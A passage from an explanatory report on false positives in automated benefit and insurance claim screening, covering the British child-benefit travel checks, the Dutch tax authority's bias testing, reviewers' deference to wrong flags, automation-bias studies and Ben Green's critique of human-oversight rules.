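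Northern Ireland had this problem in the British scheme. Someone could fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and cross the land border by car, leaving a record of departure but not of return. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants there and found that 744 of them were eligible, according to Marks. That means 90 percent of the flags in Northern Ireland were wrong, compared with about 60 percent elsewhere. Excluding Northern Ireland lowers the overall rate only from 61 to 60 percent, so an official who looked only at the overall rate would probably have missed the difference.

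When HMRC restarted its checks, it at first excluded all Northern Irish claimants. It then readmitted those who had travelled to countries other than Ireland, because their results resembled those in the rest of the UK. Only a separate analysis of Northern Irish claimants showed that the fault lay in one travel route, the one to Ireland.

People who file many claims also face a higher risk than the rate suggests. If each valid claim has the same chance f of a wrong flag, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag in k valid claims is:

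1 − (1 − f)^k

If the false-positive rate is 1 percent, a patient who submits two claims a month has a 21 percent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a year. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the chance is 2.4 percent. For members of the group with a 10 percent error rate, the chance is 92 percent.

Errors are often not independent, because whatever caused one error may still be present at the next check. Someone with irregular earnings had them in most years that Robodebt examined. If 10,000 people each file 24 valid claims and the tool wrongly flags 2,400 of those claims, the false-positive rate is 1 percent, however the errors are distributed. If the errors are independent, about 2,140 people receive at least one wrong flag, and few receive more than two. At the other extreme, the tool flags every claim from the same 100 people, and each of them has to fight the same mistake 24 times.

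### What a small test can establish

If a tool flags none of 300 valid claims in a test, its false-positive rate could still be nearly 1 percent. The chance of seeing no errors at a true rate of 1 percent would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. In a million claims, of which 990,000 were valid, that rate would mean about 9,900 wrong flags.

As a rule of thumb, if a test of n valid claims finds no errors, we can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. Supporting a rate below 0.1 percent therefore takes about 3,000 valid claims with no errors. If a test finds three errors in 300 valid claims, the estimated rate is 1 percent, but the true rate could reasonably be anywhere between about 0.2 and 2.9 percent.

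The difficulty is greater for small groups. A random test of 300 claims would include only about 15 from a group that files 5 percent of all claims. Even if the tool wrongly flagged 10 percent of that group's valid claims, it would have about a one-in-five chance of making no errors in those 15. The developer could test 6,000 claims to get about 300 from the group, but it would be less work to draw extra claims from the group and report its result separately.

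All of these calculations assume that the test claims resemble the ones the tool will review in use. If the developer picks tidy files with complete records, a larger sample will only give a more precise estimate of how the tool performs on those files.

### Delays and ruinous debts count the same

A false-positive rate counts every wrong flag equally, whatever happens next. One tool might wrongly flag 1,000 claims and delay a €50 payment by two weeks each time, so €50,000 arrives late. A second tool might screen the same number of valid claims and wrongly flag only 100, but each of those people receives a demand for €11,520, as the low-income family in the Dutch example did. The second tool's false-positive rate is a tenth of the first's, but it produces €1.15 million in demands.

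Adding up the money would be an improvement, but it would still miss much of the harm. HMRC backdated the payments it reinstated, so the eligible families eventually got their money. In the meantime they went without the benefit, which at 2026–27 rates is £27.05 a week for a first child. Some told journalists about the stress of suddenly losing the income and having to hand over bank statements and medical records. About 1,600 of the families HMRC eventually found eligible waited until after December for confirmation. These were false positives but not wrongful denials, since HMRC eventually corrected them. Most of the harm came from suspending payments before anyone had checked.

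HMRC could not calculate an average time for reinstating payments, so it is hard to know how long families waited. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. HMRC pointed to this low total when the auditors asked about claimants' experience. But the total excludes people who did not ask for compensation and those who could not show the financial loss or distress HMRC required.

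### When reviewers' decisions define the errors

Calculating a false-positive rate requires knowing which of the flagged claims were valid. An agency's own reviewers are one existing source of this information. The agency counts a flag as an error by the tool if a reviewer overturns it and as correct if the reviewer upholds it.

This is cheap, but it is circular. The reviewers are there to catch the tool's mistakes, and the method counts only the mistakes they catch. Call the share of wrong flags that reviewers uphold the deference rate, d. The rate the agency records is then approximately:

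recorded false-positive rate = f × (1 − d)

If the true false-positive rate is 1 percent and reviewers uphold 90 percent of wrong flags, perhaps because they are short of time or trust the tool, the agency records a rate of 0.1 percent.

In the example of a million claims with a base rate of 1 percent, the tool makes 9,900 wrong flags. Reviewers overturn 990 of them and refuse the other 8,910 valid claims. The agency records each of these refusals as an invalid claim that the tool caught. If reviewers also uphold all 8,000 right flags, the agency believes it has stopped 16,910 invalid claims, more than twice the 8,000 it really stopped. It thinks that 5.5 percent of the flags were wrong, when the true share is 55 percent. It may conclude that fraud is more common than it had thought and decide to screen more claims.

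| Deference rate | Wrong flags overturned | Wrongful denials | Recorded false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,900 | 0 | 1% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 4,950 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 990 | 8,910 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 9,801 | 0.01% |
| 100% | 0 | 9,900 | 0% |

The tool is the same in every row. As the reviewers become less careful, more people lose money they were entitled to, yet the recorded false-positive rate falls. It reaches zero if the reviewers agree with every flag.

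Comparisons between organisations can go wrong in the same way. Suppose one insurer's tool has a true false-positive rate of 0.2 percent and its careful reviewers uphold only 10 percent of the wrong flags, so its recorded rate is 0.18 percent. A second insurer's tool has a true rate of 1 percent and its reviewers uphold 90 percent of the wrong flags, so its recorded rate is 0.1 percent. The second insurer's recorded rate is lower, but if each receives 990,000 valid claims, it wrongly denies 8,910 of them and the first wrongly denies 198. A recorded rate of 0.1 percent could equally come from an accurate tool with excellent reviewers, and nobody could tell the difference from that rate alone.

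Including successful appeals in the count would capture some of the missing errors. But if one in ten of the 8,910 people appealed and 70 percent of those appeals succeeded, the agency would add only about 620 errors, and the recorded rate would rise to 0.16 percent. Complaints are no more reliable. HMRC told the National Audit Office that complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not increase in the autumn of 2025. Yet phone calls from people caught up in the travel-data enquiries rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 3,205 in the week of 27 October.

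An agency can create the same circularity without deferential reviewers if it treats silence as proof of ineligibility. In the British pilot, HMRC stopped paying people who did not respond. The results list every enquiry as either eligible or ineligible, so people who never answered were presumably counted as ineligible. The count of eligible people also rose over time. Ministers told parliament that 933 of the 3,656 people who received enquiry letters were eligible, but by 2026 the auditors' figure was 1,411. The most likely reason is that some people proved their eligibility late. If so, the early results missed about a third of the wrong flags that were eventually found.

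In the larger scheme, the share of closed cases found ineligible depended heavily on when it was counted. According to Marks, it was 8 percent in December 2025, 41 percent in February 2026 and 39 percent in July. HMRC could close a case quickly once someone had proved eligibility, so most of the cases closed early involved eligible people. Between December and February, the number of ineligible cases rose from about 1,000 to 9,600. That would fit a large batch of unanswered letters reaching their deadline, but HMRC's figures do not separate people who had left the country from people who did not reply. By July the number had fallen to 9,300 as some decisions were reversed.

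Conversely, some of the 14,400 people HMRC counted as eligible may have been living abroad. From late October 2025, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. HMRC thinks this explains why it found fewer ineligible claimants than in the pilot, and the National Audit Office agrees that it probably lowered the standard of evidence. The true share of wrong flags could be above or below 61 percent, and it is impossible to tell which from HMRC's records alone.

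Testing a new version of a tool against old decisions can hide its false positives if the reviewers who made those decisions saw an earlier version's advice and mostly followed it. A new version that wrongly flags the same valid claims as the earlier one will match the records and appear accurate, while one that correctly passes those claims will appear to have missed invalid ones.

### Checking a random sample independently

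The agency can solve this problem by having examiners who had no part in the original decisions review a random sample of flagged and unflagged claims. It first removes the tool's advice and the first reviewer's decision from each file. The examiners then determine whether each claim is valid, with enough time to ask the claimant for anything missing. The agency compares their findings with what the tool and the reviewers did only after the examiners have finished.

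Suppose the agency draws 1,000 of the 17,900 flagged claims. The examiners should find about 553 of them valid, give or take about 30. Applying that share to all the flags gives an estimate of roughly 9,900 wrong ones, and dividing this by the total number of valid claims gives a false-positive rate of about 1 percent. The agency can then look up what the first reviewers did with those 553 claims. If they upheld the flags on about 498, the deference rate is 90 percent. The first reviewers' decisions don't affect the estimate of the tool's errors.

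Sampling the flagged claims separately makes sense because a random draw of 1,000 from the full million would contain only about 18 of them, ten wrongly flagged, which is too few to learn much from. Including unflagged claims as well lets the agency estimate how many invalid claims the tool misses, and keeps the examiners from assuming that every file they review is suspect.

The sample has to be random, because claims that reach the examiners through appeals or a manager's choice may differ from the rest. The examiners also must not see the tool's advice, because they might defer to it as the first reviewers did.

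This takes skilled work. At two hours a claim, 1,000 claims would take one examiner about a year. That is a modest amount of work compared with the harm of 8,910 wrongful denials, though a small agency might struggle to spare the time.

Some claims will also have no clear answer. Two competent clinicians may disagree about whether a treatment was necessary, or a former employer may have destroyed the payslips. An agency should report these cases separately and not count them as correct flags. If the examiners find 500 of the 1,000 claims valid and 400 invalid, and cannot resolve the remaining 100, then between 50 and 60 percent of the sampled flags were wrong. This range is less precise than a single number, but it is still far above the 5.5 percent in the agency's own records.

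HMRC partly did this when it restarted its scheme in 2026. A separate team checked how staff had handled every case, and HMRC called and texted claimants to offer help and find out whether they had understood the letters. These calls and texts should leave fewer cases in which HMRC has to guess why a claimant did not reply.

### Why tests for bias need sensitive data

To find out whether a tool makes more mistakes with one ethnic group than another, an agency has to know which group each claimant belongs to. European data-protection law gives ethnicity special protection, and the Dutch scandal is a good reason for it. But deleting the data does not remove the bias if other indicators act as proxies for ethnicity, as they probably did in the Dutch risk model. Without the data, an agency can't check whether they do.

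A tester could guess people's ethnicity from their surnames or neighbourhoods. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 10 percent of valid claims from one group and 0.5 percent from everyone else. If only half of the people the tester assigns to the group belong to it, the group's measured rate is about 5 percent. The test still shows a disparity, but at about half its real size, and it might miss a smaller one.

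Reliable data on ethnicity would not be enough to test for bias if the agency counted only the flags its reviewers overturned as errors. Suppose the true false-positive rate is 2 percent for one group and 0.2 percent for another, and reviewers uphold 95 percent of the wrong flags against the first group but only 50 percent against the second. The recorded false-positive rate is then 0.1 percent for both groups, even though the first has ten times the true error rate and 19 times the rate of wrongful denial. A test for bias therefore also needs independent checks of a sample from each group.

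The Dutch tax authority now faces this problem with the more than 100 automated selection tools it uses for tasks such as choosing tax returns to check. The national data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked it for a plan to test them and received the plan by the deadline of 1 December 2025 (*Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak*, 2026). The tax authority aims to finish testing the highest-risk tools by the end of 2026.

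Monterie (2026) reports in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* that the regulator has since allowed the tax authority to use specially protected data to test for bias and analyse its causes, provided that it already holds the data lawfully. The use must be strictly necessary to prevent discrimination, and citizens' fundamental rights need extra protection. The regulator regards this as a temporary arrangement for carrying out the plan. It expects the tax authority to look for a permanent solution, and mentions a law permitting experiments as one option.

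This compromise is sensible but narrow. It does not let the tax authority start collecting people's ethnicity, so tests for groups that its records do not identify will remain difficult. Other organisations also cannot rely on it as a general ruling, because the regulator considers the answer to depend on the situation.

The regulator did not prescribe how the tax authority should correct any bias it finds, but it said the authority may not simply add a characteristic such as ethnicity to the tool and weight it to even out the results. Doing so would make the tool treat two otherwise identical people differently because of their ethnicity, even if the aim was to help. The regulator also warned, as Monterie notes, that correcting for bias can make a tool less accurate and must not lead to arbitrary decisions.

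*Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (Dagblad010, 11 November 2026) reported that the Dutch tax authority had failed ten of the regulator's twelve checks on its data protection. The regulator found that the authority still did too little to prevent discrimination in its automated selection. The authority also could not show that people were meaningfully involved in decisions that used its algorithms.

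## How reviewers respond to a tool's flags

The example of a million claims assumed that reviewers upheld 90 percent of the wrong flags, which caused 8,910 wrongful denials. Experiments with officials, caseworkers and doctors suggest that professionals follow, or fail to notice, between a third and three-quarters of the mistakes a tool shows them. The rate depends a good deal on what they can see and how much time they have, and a high rate does not always mean that they were careless.

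### Why a reviewer upholds a wrong flag

Trusting the tool can be a reasonable policy. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 claims as invalid and is right about 950 of them. A reviewer who judged the same claims without the tool's advice, and was right 80 percent of the time, would recognise 40 of the 50 valid claims but mistake 190 of the 950 invalid ones for valid. The reviewer would disagree with the tool on 230 claims and be right about only 40 of them, or 17 percent.

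| Reviewer's policy | Wrongful denials | Invalid claims paid |
|---|---|---|
| Uphold every flag | 50 | 0 |
| Overrule the tool at every disagreement | 10 | 190 |

If all mistakes count equally, upholding every flag is better than overruling the tool, because it produces 50 mistakes instead of 200. But overruling the tool spares 40 people a wrongful denial and adds 190 improper payments. It is therefore the better policy for anyone who considers a wrongful denial at least five times as bad as an improper payment, which is easy to accept when a family could lose its home.

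The tool's accuracy matters too. If 550 of the 1,000 flags were wrong, the same reviewer would be right in 440 of 530 disagreements and should usually overrule the tool. Reviewers rarely know how reliable their tool is, and an agency that counts only overturned flags as errors cannot tell them. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes engineering models in which people look at information according to its value and the effort needed to get it. By that standard, checking a reliable tool less often is sensible.

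A reviewer shows automation bias when they have, or could easily get, evidence that a flag is wrong and do not use it. The idea comes largely from aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which drew on studies of pilots, doctors and soldiers and attributed the bias to how people divide limited attention between tasks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. Wrongful denials result only from commission errors, in which the person acts on a wrong flag.

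Time limits what even a careful reviewer can find. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model checked drafts of company accounts for planted errors and could look up only a set number of lines in the original statements. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. People may not improve at the same rate, but a reviewer with time to open only one document in a file faces a similar limit. In the example of a million claims, the tool produced 17,900 flags. At two hours each, they would occupy about 18 full-time reviewers for a year. At six minutes each, one reviewer could check them all in that time. A manager who sets a quota therefore also limits how thoroughly reviewers can check each flag.

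Reviewers may also uphold flags for fear of blame, because they can partly blame the tool if a flag they upheld was wrong, but not if they overruled a correct one. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that officials may follow a computer's advice to minimise their own responsibility. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which having to answer to others reduced automation bias. The effect probably depends on what people have to answer for. If managers ask only about improper payments, accountability would push reviewers towards accepting the tool's flags.

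A reviewer may have no basis for disagreeing with a flag. If the screen shows that a claimant was overpaid but not when the claimant worked, even an expert can only accept the figure or guess. Telling reviewers to be more vigilant will not help if they have six minutes and no payslips to check the figure against.

### When a child-welfare tool displayed wrong scores

Most research on human review uses invented cases, because planting errors in real ones would be unethical. A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare exception. Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that scored each report from 1 to 20. If the score for the child's risk of being removed from home was 18 or more, the screen labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's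 approval not to investigate.

For a time, the fault fed incorrect information into the model, so some scores on the workers' screens were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. The workers investigated 66 percent of all reports with the mandatory label, and 57 percent of those labeled by mistake. They could therefore recognize mistaken labels to some extent, and acted on this even though it meant going to a supervisor.

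Workers still followed more than half of the mistaken labels, but the tool did not cause all of those investigations. Workers investigated about 45 percent of reports overall, both before and after the tool arrived, and would have looked into some of these families anyway. A deference rate also includes mistakes the tool did not cause, because it measures how many wrong flags survive review, and reviewers would have made some of the same mistakes alone.

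The workers were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Their judgement seems to have been sound, since among the families investigated in that band, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low, but to only 15 percent of the others. For scores that were too high, there was a clear sign of correction only in the top band. This second finding is less encouraging for claim screening, which harms people when it overestimates the risk they pose.

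De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well because they had heard the call, could still open the original records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers were unsure whether staff hired after the tool was introduced would do as well. Like Dutch officials, the workers saw a score without reasons, but they were free to dismiss a report that did not seem serious.

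The study covers decisions through 2017, when such tools typically displayed a number. Many reviewers now receive written advice from a language model, which can sound convincing even when it is wrong.

### What professionals do with wrong advice from language models

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers, recruited in mid-2025 from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about who qualifies for food stamps and how much they should receive. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance so they could control how many were wrong, which ranged from none to 21 per caseworker.

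The researchers measured the effect of wrong advice on 35 of the questions. The control group answered 38 percent of these correctly, while caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion answered 18.5 percent correctly, about half as many. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, from 75 percent to about 30 percent. Lack of knowledge cannot explain that drop, since most people in the control group knew the answers.

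The caseworkers help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. The government officials who decide claims have more training in the food-stamp rules and might be better at resisting wrong advice. The questions were also hypothetical, the caseworkers typically spent 37 seconds on each, and over a third of them failed an attention check. The researchers kept these participants in their main results, reasoning that real caseworkers are also busy and distracted.

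Doctors trained in AI also did worse when its recommendations contained errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the loss on those cases was about twice as large. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

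Wrong advice is harder to resist when evidence appears to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each. The doctors recorded their own answer to each question, then saw an AI assistant's answer with citations to medical sources. They judged whether the sources supported the assistant's answer and could change their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

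In 48 instances the doctor was right at first and the assistant was wrong. The doctors kept their correct answer in 31, or 65 percent. They kept it in 23 of the 25 instances where they thought none of the citations supported the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. A hard question might both bring up misleading sources and leave the doctor less certain. Even so, the gap is large enough to worry a payer whose tool attaches a passage from the coverage rules to each recommended refusal. Explanations do not solve the problem by themselves. In an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

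People also miss many errors when their only task is to check a machine's work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44 percent of the planted errors. They caught 55 percent of the largest errors but 29 percent of the smallest, and they wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings.

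| Study | Who reviewed | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Child-welfare call workers | Mistaken mandatory labels they followed | 57% |
| Gosciak and colleagues | Benefits caseworkers | Correct answers lost because of wrong advice | About 51% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology doctors | Correct answers they abandoned when the advice was wrong | 35% |
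| *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, citing Biro | Doctors | Planted errors they missed | About 67–75% |
| *EduPanel* | Teaching experts | Planted errors they missed | 56% |

The figures are not strictly comparable, and none of the participants were reviewing reimbursement claims. The figures make a deference rate near zero look unlikely, but they don't support assuming 90 percent either, unless the reviewers have less time or information than most of these participants had.

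### Selective adherence

A reviewer may also trust a tool more when its advice fits a stereotype, a pattern known as selective adherence. Two experiments tested this by giving participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some participants were given an algorithm's prediction and others a human expert's. They followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, so the experiments found no automation bias. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

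The researchers later repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, shortly after the childcare-benefits scandal, and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The officials had just seen discrimination bring down a government and may have been unusually alert to it. Selective adherence is therefore not an established habit among officials, but this one result is not enough to conclude that they are immune to it.

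The absence of automation bias here means only that people gave an algorithm no more credit than a human expert. They might still follow bad advice from either, and a claimant can lose money when a reviewer accepts a wrong flag, even if the reviewer would have trusted a colleague just as much.

Selective adherence can produce unequal results even when a tool's error rate is the same for every group. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 1 percent of valid claims from each of two groups, but reviewers uphold 90 percent of the wrong flags against one group and 30 percent against the other. Valid claims from the first group are then denied three times as often, and a test of the tool alone would not detect the difference. Field evidence is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that call workers' willingness to follow the tool made racial disparities worse, whereas some studies of American judges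 found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

### Do reviewers check an accurate tool less?

An accurate tool might weaken review because reviewers rarely see it make an error. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which tests AI advice on medical consultations, states that high accuracy can increase the risk that people accept errors without detecting them. If so, a tool with a lower false-positive rate could do more harm than one with a higher rate.

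Studies of people who monitor machines give good support to part of this claim. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of failure and trust the system too much. In an experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detected more of the automation's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole task by hand. Making a tool less reliable would therefore not restore the attention people give to work they do themselves.

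Studies of visual search also find that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The message matters* reports that this effect contributes to missed cancers even among expert readers of mammograms. A reviewer looking for the occasional wrong flag has a somewhat similar task, although reading a file is slower and more deliberate than scanning an image.

Other findings do not fit the claim. In the food-stamp trial, caseworkers said they followed the chatbot about 70 percent of the time, and this did not vary significantly with its accuracy. They could hardly have adjusted, since their estimates of its accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). Some distrusted even a perfect chatbot, and caseworkers who had one still answered 35 percent of hard questions wrong. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often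 underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, possibly because they expect perfection and react strongly to a mistake. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, an experiment with 16 people, found that their minds wandered just as much whether the automation was reliable or not.

The food-stamp trial is the closest of these studies to claims review, but it took each caseworker only about half an hour, and complacency may take months of uneventful work to develop. The older monitoring experiments are more like that routine, but their participants watched for a failure rather than reading the evidence on one person's case. It remains plausible that reviewers become complacent with long-term use, though nobody has yet shown this in officials reviewing claims.

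Reviewers can also see wrong flags often even when the false-positive rate is low, because they see only flagged claims. In the example of a million claims, more than half of the flags were wrong. Wrong flags become rare only if the false-positive rate is low and many claims are invalid. If 20 percent of claims are invalid and the false-positive rate is 0.1 percent, about one flag in 200 is wrong, so someone who reviews 40 flags a day would see about one wrong flag a week.

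Deference can also rise when reviewers are as attentive as before. Suppose a tool makes 100 wrong flags, 60 glaring and 40 subtle. Reviewers catch 80 percent of the glaring errors and 20 percent of the subtle ones, so they uphold 12 and 32 respectively, or 44 in all. If a new version of the tool no longer makes the glaring errors, reviewers who work exactly as before will uphold 32 of the remaining 40 wrong flags. The share of wrong flags they uphold has risen from 44 to 80 percent, although fewer people are wrongly denied. The experts in *EduPanel* missed small errors far more often than large ones, which suggests that this could easily happen. An agency that sees deference rise after an upgrade should therefore check which errors remain before it blames its staff.

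### Wrongful denials after review and appeal

Whether a more accurate tool can do more harm is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let f be the false-positive rate, d the deference rate, and c the share of wrongful denials that appeals correct. The number that remain is then:

remaining wrongful denials = valid claims × f × d × (1 − c)

The table applies this to 990,000 valid claims when appeals correct 5 percent of the wrongful denials.

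| False-positive rate | Deference rate | Wrong flags | Upheld by reviewers | Remaining after appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 9,900 | 8,910 | 8,465 |
| 3% | 20% | 29,700 | 5,940 | 5,643 |
| 1% | 20% | 9,900 | 1,980 | 1,881 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 990 | 990 | 941 |

The tool with a 3 percent false-positive rate leads to a third fewer wrongful denials than the tool with a 1 percent rate, because its reviewers catch four out of five errors. An agency that compared the two procedures by false-positive rate alone would choose the more harmful one.

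Replacing a tool with a more accurate one increases wrongful denials only if deference, the share of wrong flags that reviewers uphold, grows by a larger factor than the false-positive rate shrinks. If the false-positive rate falls from 3 percent to 1 percent, deference would have to rise from 20 percent to more than 60 percent. Because deference can't exceed 100 percent, cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth can increase wrongful denials only if reviewers had previously upheld fewer than one wrong flag in ten. None of the professionals in the experiments came close to upholding so few overall. A large improvement in accuracy will therefore almost always reduce wrongful denials, even if reviewers stop checking altogether, but a modest one may not, particularly if the reviewers were careful to begin with.

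Careful review also takes time, which the formula leaves out. If both tools correctly flag 8,000 invalid claims, the one with the 3 percent rate sends reviewers 37,700 files, compared with 17,900 for the other. With the same staff, each file gets less than half the time, and deference might soon rise above 20 percent. If the payer suspends payment as soon as the tool flags a claim, as the British and Dutch authorities did, the less accurate tool also interrupts payment for 29,700 people with valid claims instead of 9,900, even if reviewers later correct most of the mistakes.

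### How reviewers do without a tool

Officials also make mistakes without any software. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites estimates that 20 to 40 percent of decisions in the US Department of Labor's workers' compensation system contain errors, and that 44 percent of food stamp denials are incorrect. Some of those denials may involve procedural mistakes for people who were ineligible anyway, but a tool could still make many errors and be more accurate than these officials.

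The 44 percent figure for food stamps is a share of denials, so it should be compared with the share of denials that are wrong after human review of a tool's flags, not with the tool's false-positive rate. If reviewers in the example uphold all 8,000 correct flags, 53 percent of denials are wrong with the 1 percent tool and deferential reviewers, and 43 percent are wrong with the 3 percent tool and careful reviewers. By this measure, the first procedure is worse than the existing food-stamp system and the second is about the same. The comparison is rough because the share of invalid claims may differ.

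The number of claims an agency examines also matters. Suppose it has no tool and its staff check 50,000 of the million claims at random. If they wrongly refuse 10 percent of the 49,500 valid ones and appeals correct 5 percent of those refusals, about 4,700 wrongful denials remain. That is far fewer than the 8,465 in the first row of the table, even though the staff are ten times as likely as the tool to misjudge a valid claim they examine. But the staff can find at most 500 invalid claims, while the tool finds 8,000. The expansion of reviews under Robodebt involved a similar trade-off.

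Advice often makes professionals more accurate on average. Even the least accurate chatbots in the food-stamp trial, which were right 53 to 73 percent of the time, raised caseworkers' scores from 49 to 57 percent. This is surprising because earlier research suggested that an aid less than about 70 to 75 percent reliable can be worse than none. The caseworkers probably benefited because they found the questions so hard. Doctors have gained less consistently. In one randomised trial that *AI Consilium* reviews, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning.

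A tool that reduces errors on average can also shift harm onto people who would have been treated correctly without it. The doctors in Chanda's study corrected almost five wrong answers for every right one they abandoned, a clear net benefit. But in claims review, if a wrong flag leads an official to reject a valid claim they would otherwise have paid, the claimant gets no benefit from the errors the tool prevented in other cases.

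### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Lawmakers have often responded to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to be involved. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that do this. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress the discretion of the official who decides, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the protection these rules depend on, and that the rules therefore help agencies adopt flawed tools.

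An agency can easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each result. Giving reviewers real discretion may not help much either. Police in London judged a facial-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and American judges frequently detained defendants whom a risk tool had advised releasing. None of the documents defines meaningful involvement precisely enough to test. Green also sees a contradiction in adopting a tool because it outperforms the staff and then relying on the same staff to catch its mistakes.

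The second part of Green's argument is that rules requiring human oversight help the agency justify using a flawed tool. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that the score is pointless if it isn't allowed to change a sentence, and that if it is allowed to, it still has all the defects that troubled the court. Human oversight also shifts blame to lower-level staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigators, even though he had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

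The British child-benefit scheme fits this pattern. HMRC could point out that its staff had made every decision to suspend payments, but most of the completed suspensions affected eligible people.

De-Arteaga and colleagues' study of Allegheny County supports a more hopeful view. The county would have acted on every mistaken label if it had automated its decisions, and they conclude that people with real autonomy can guard against such errors. Green cites the study but gives more weight to the larger body of evidence against this view. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed officials who use algorithmic tools and found that most combined a tool's advice with their own judgement, while some avoided the tools and few simply deferred. Interviews are weaker evidence here, though, because people may not notice when they defer. The food-stamp caseworkers, for instance, had almost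 no idea how good their chatbot was.

Much of Green's evidence on harmful overrides comes from predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which no record can settle when the judge decides. But a reviewer can usually look up or ask whether someone worked in a particular fortnight or whether a patient received a treatment. Even a reviewer who is less accurate than the tool overall can therefore correct it by consulting information the tool didn't have. Medical necessity is harder to check, since it often requires predicting how a patient will fare without the treatment.

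These replies weaken Green's first point more than his second. Reviewers can catch a useful share of errors under good conditions, and Green accepts that better design might help them catch more, though he calls how much more an open empirical question. But a rule that only requires a reviewer guarantees none of those conditions, and an agency can cite it to defend a tool without knowing how many wrong flags its reviewers uphold. Green does not propose removing reviewers, but he would require agencies to justify each tool in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. Agencies could not use the tool until the public had been able to examine the justification and the tool had received approval.

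## How AI-assisted reimbursement review works today

The US government relies on the kind of human oversight that Green criticised. Since January 2026, private companies in a six-state pilot have used AI to help decide whether Medicare, the federal health programme for people aged 65 and over and some people with disabilities, should cover certain treatments. A clinician must review every refusal. Much is now public about the pilot's delays and refusals, but not about how often its tools are wrong.

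### From a medical record to a decision

Suppose a doctor wants to give a patient a steroid injection for back pain. The doctor's office sends the payer a request with billing codes, clinical notes and scans. Software extracts the relevant facts, some from free text or scanned pages, and compares them with the payer's coverage rules. A simplified rule might require at least four weeks of pain and evidence that physiotherapy did not help.

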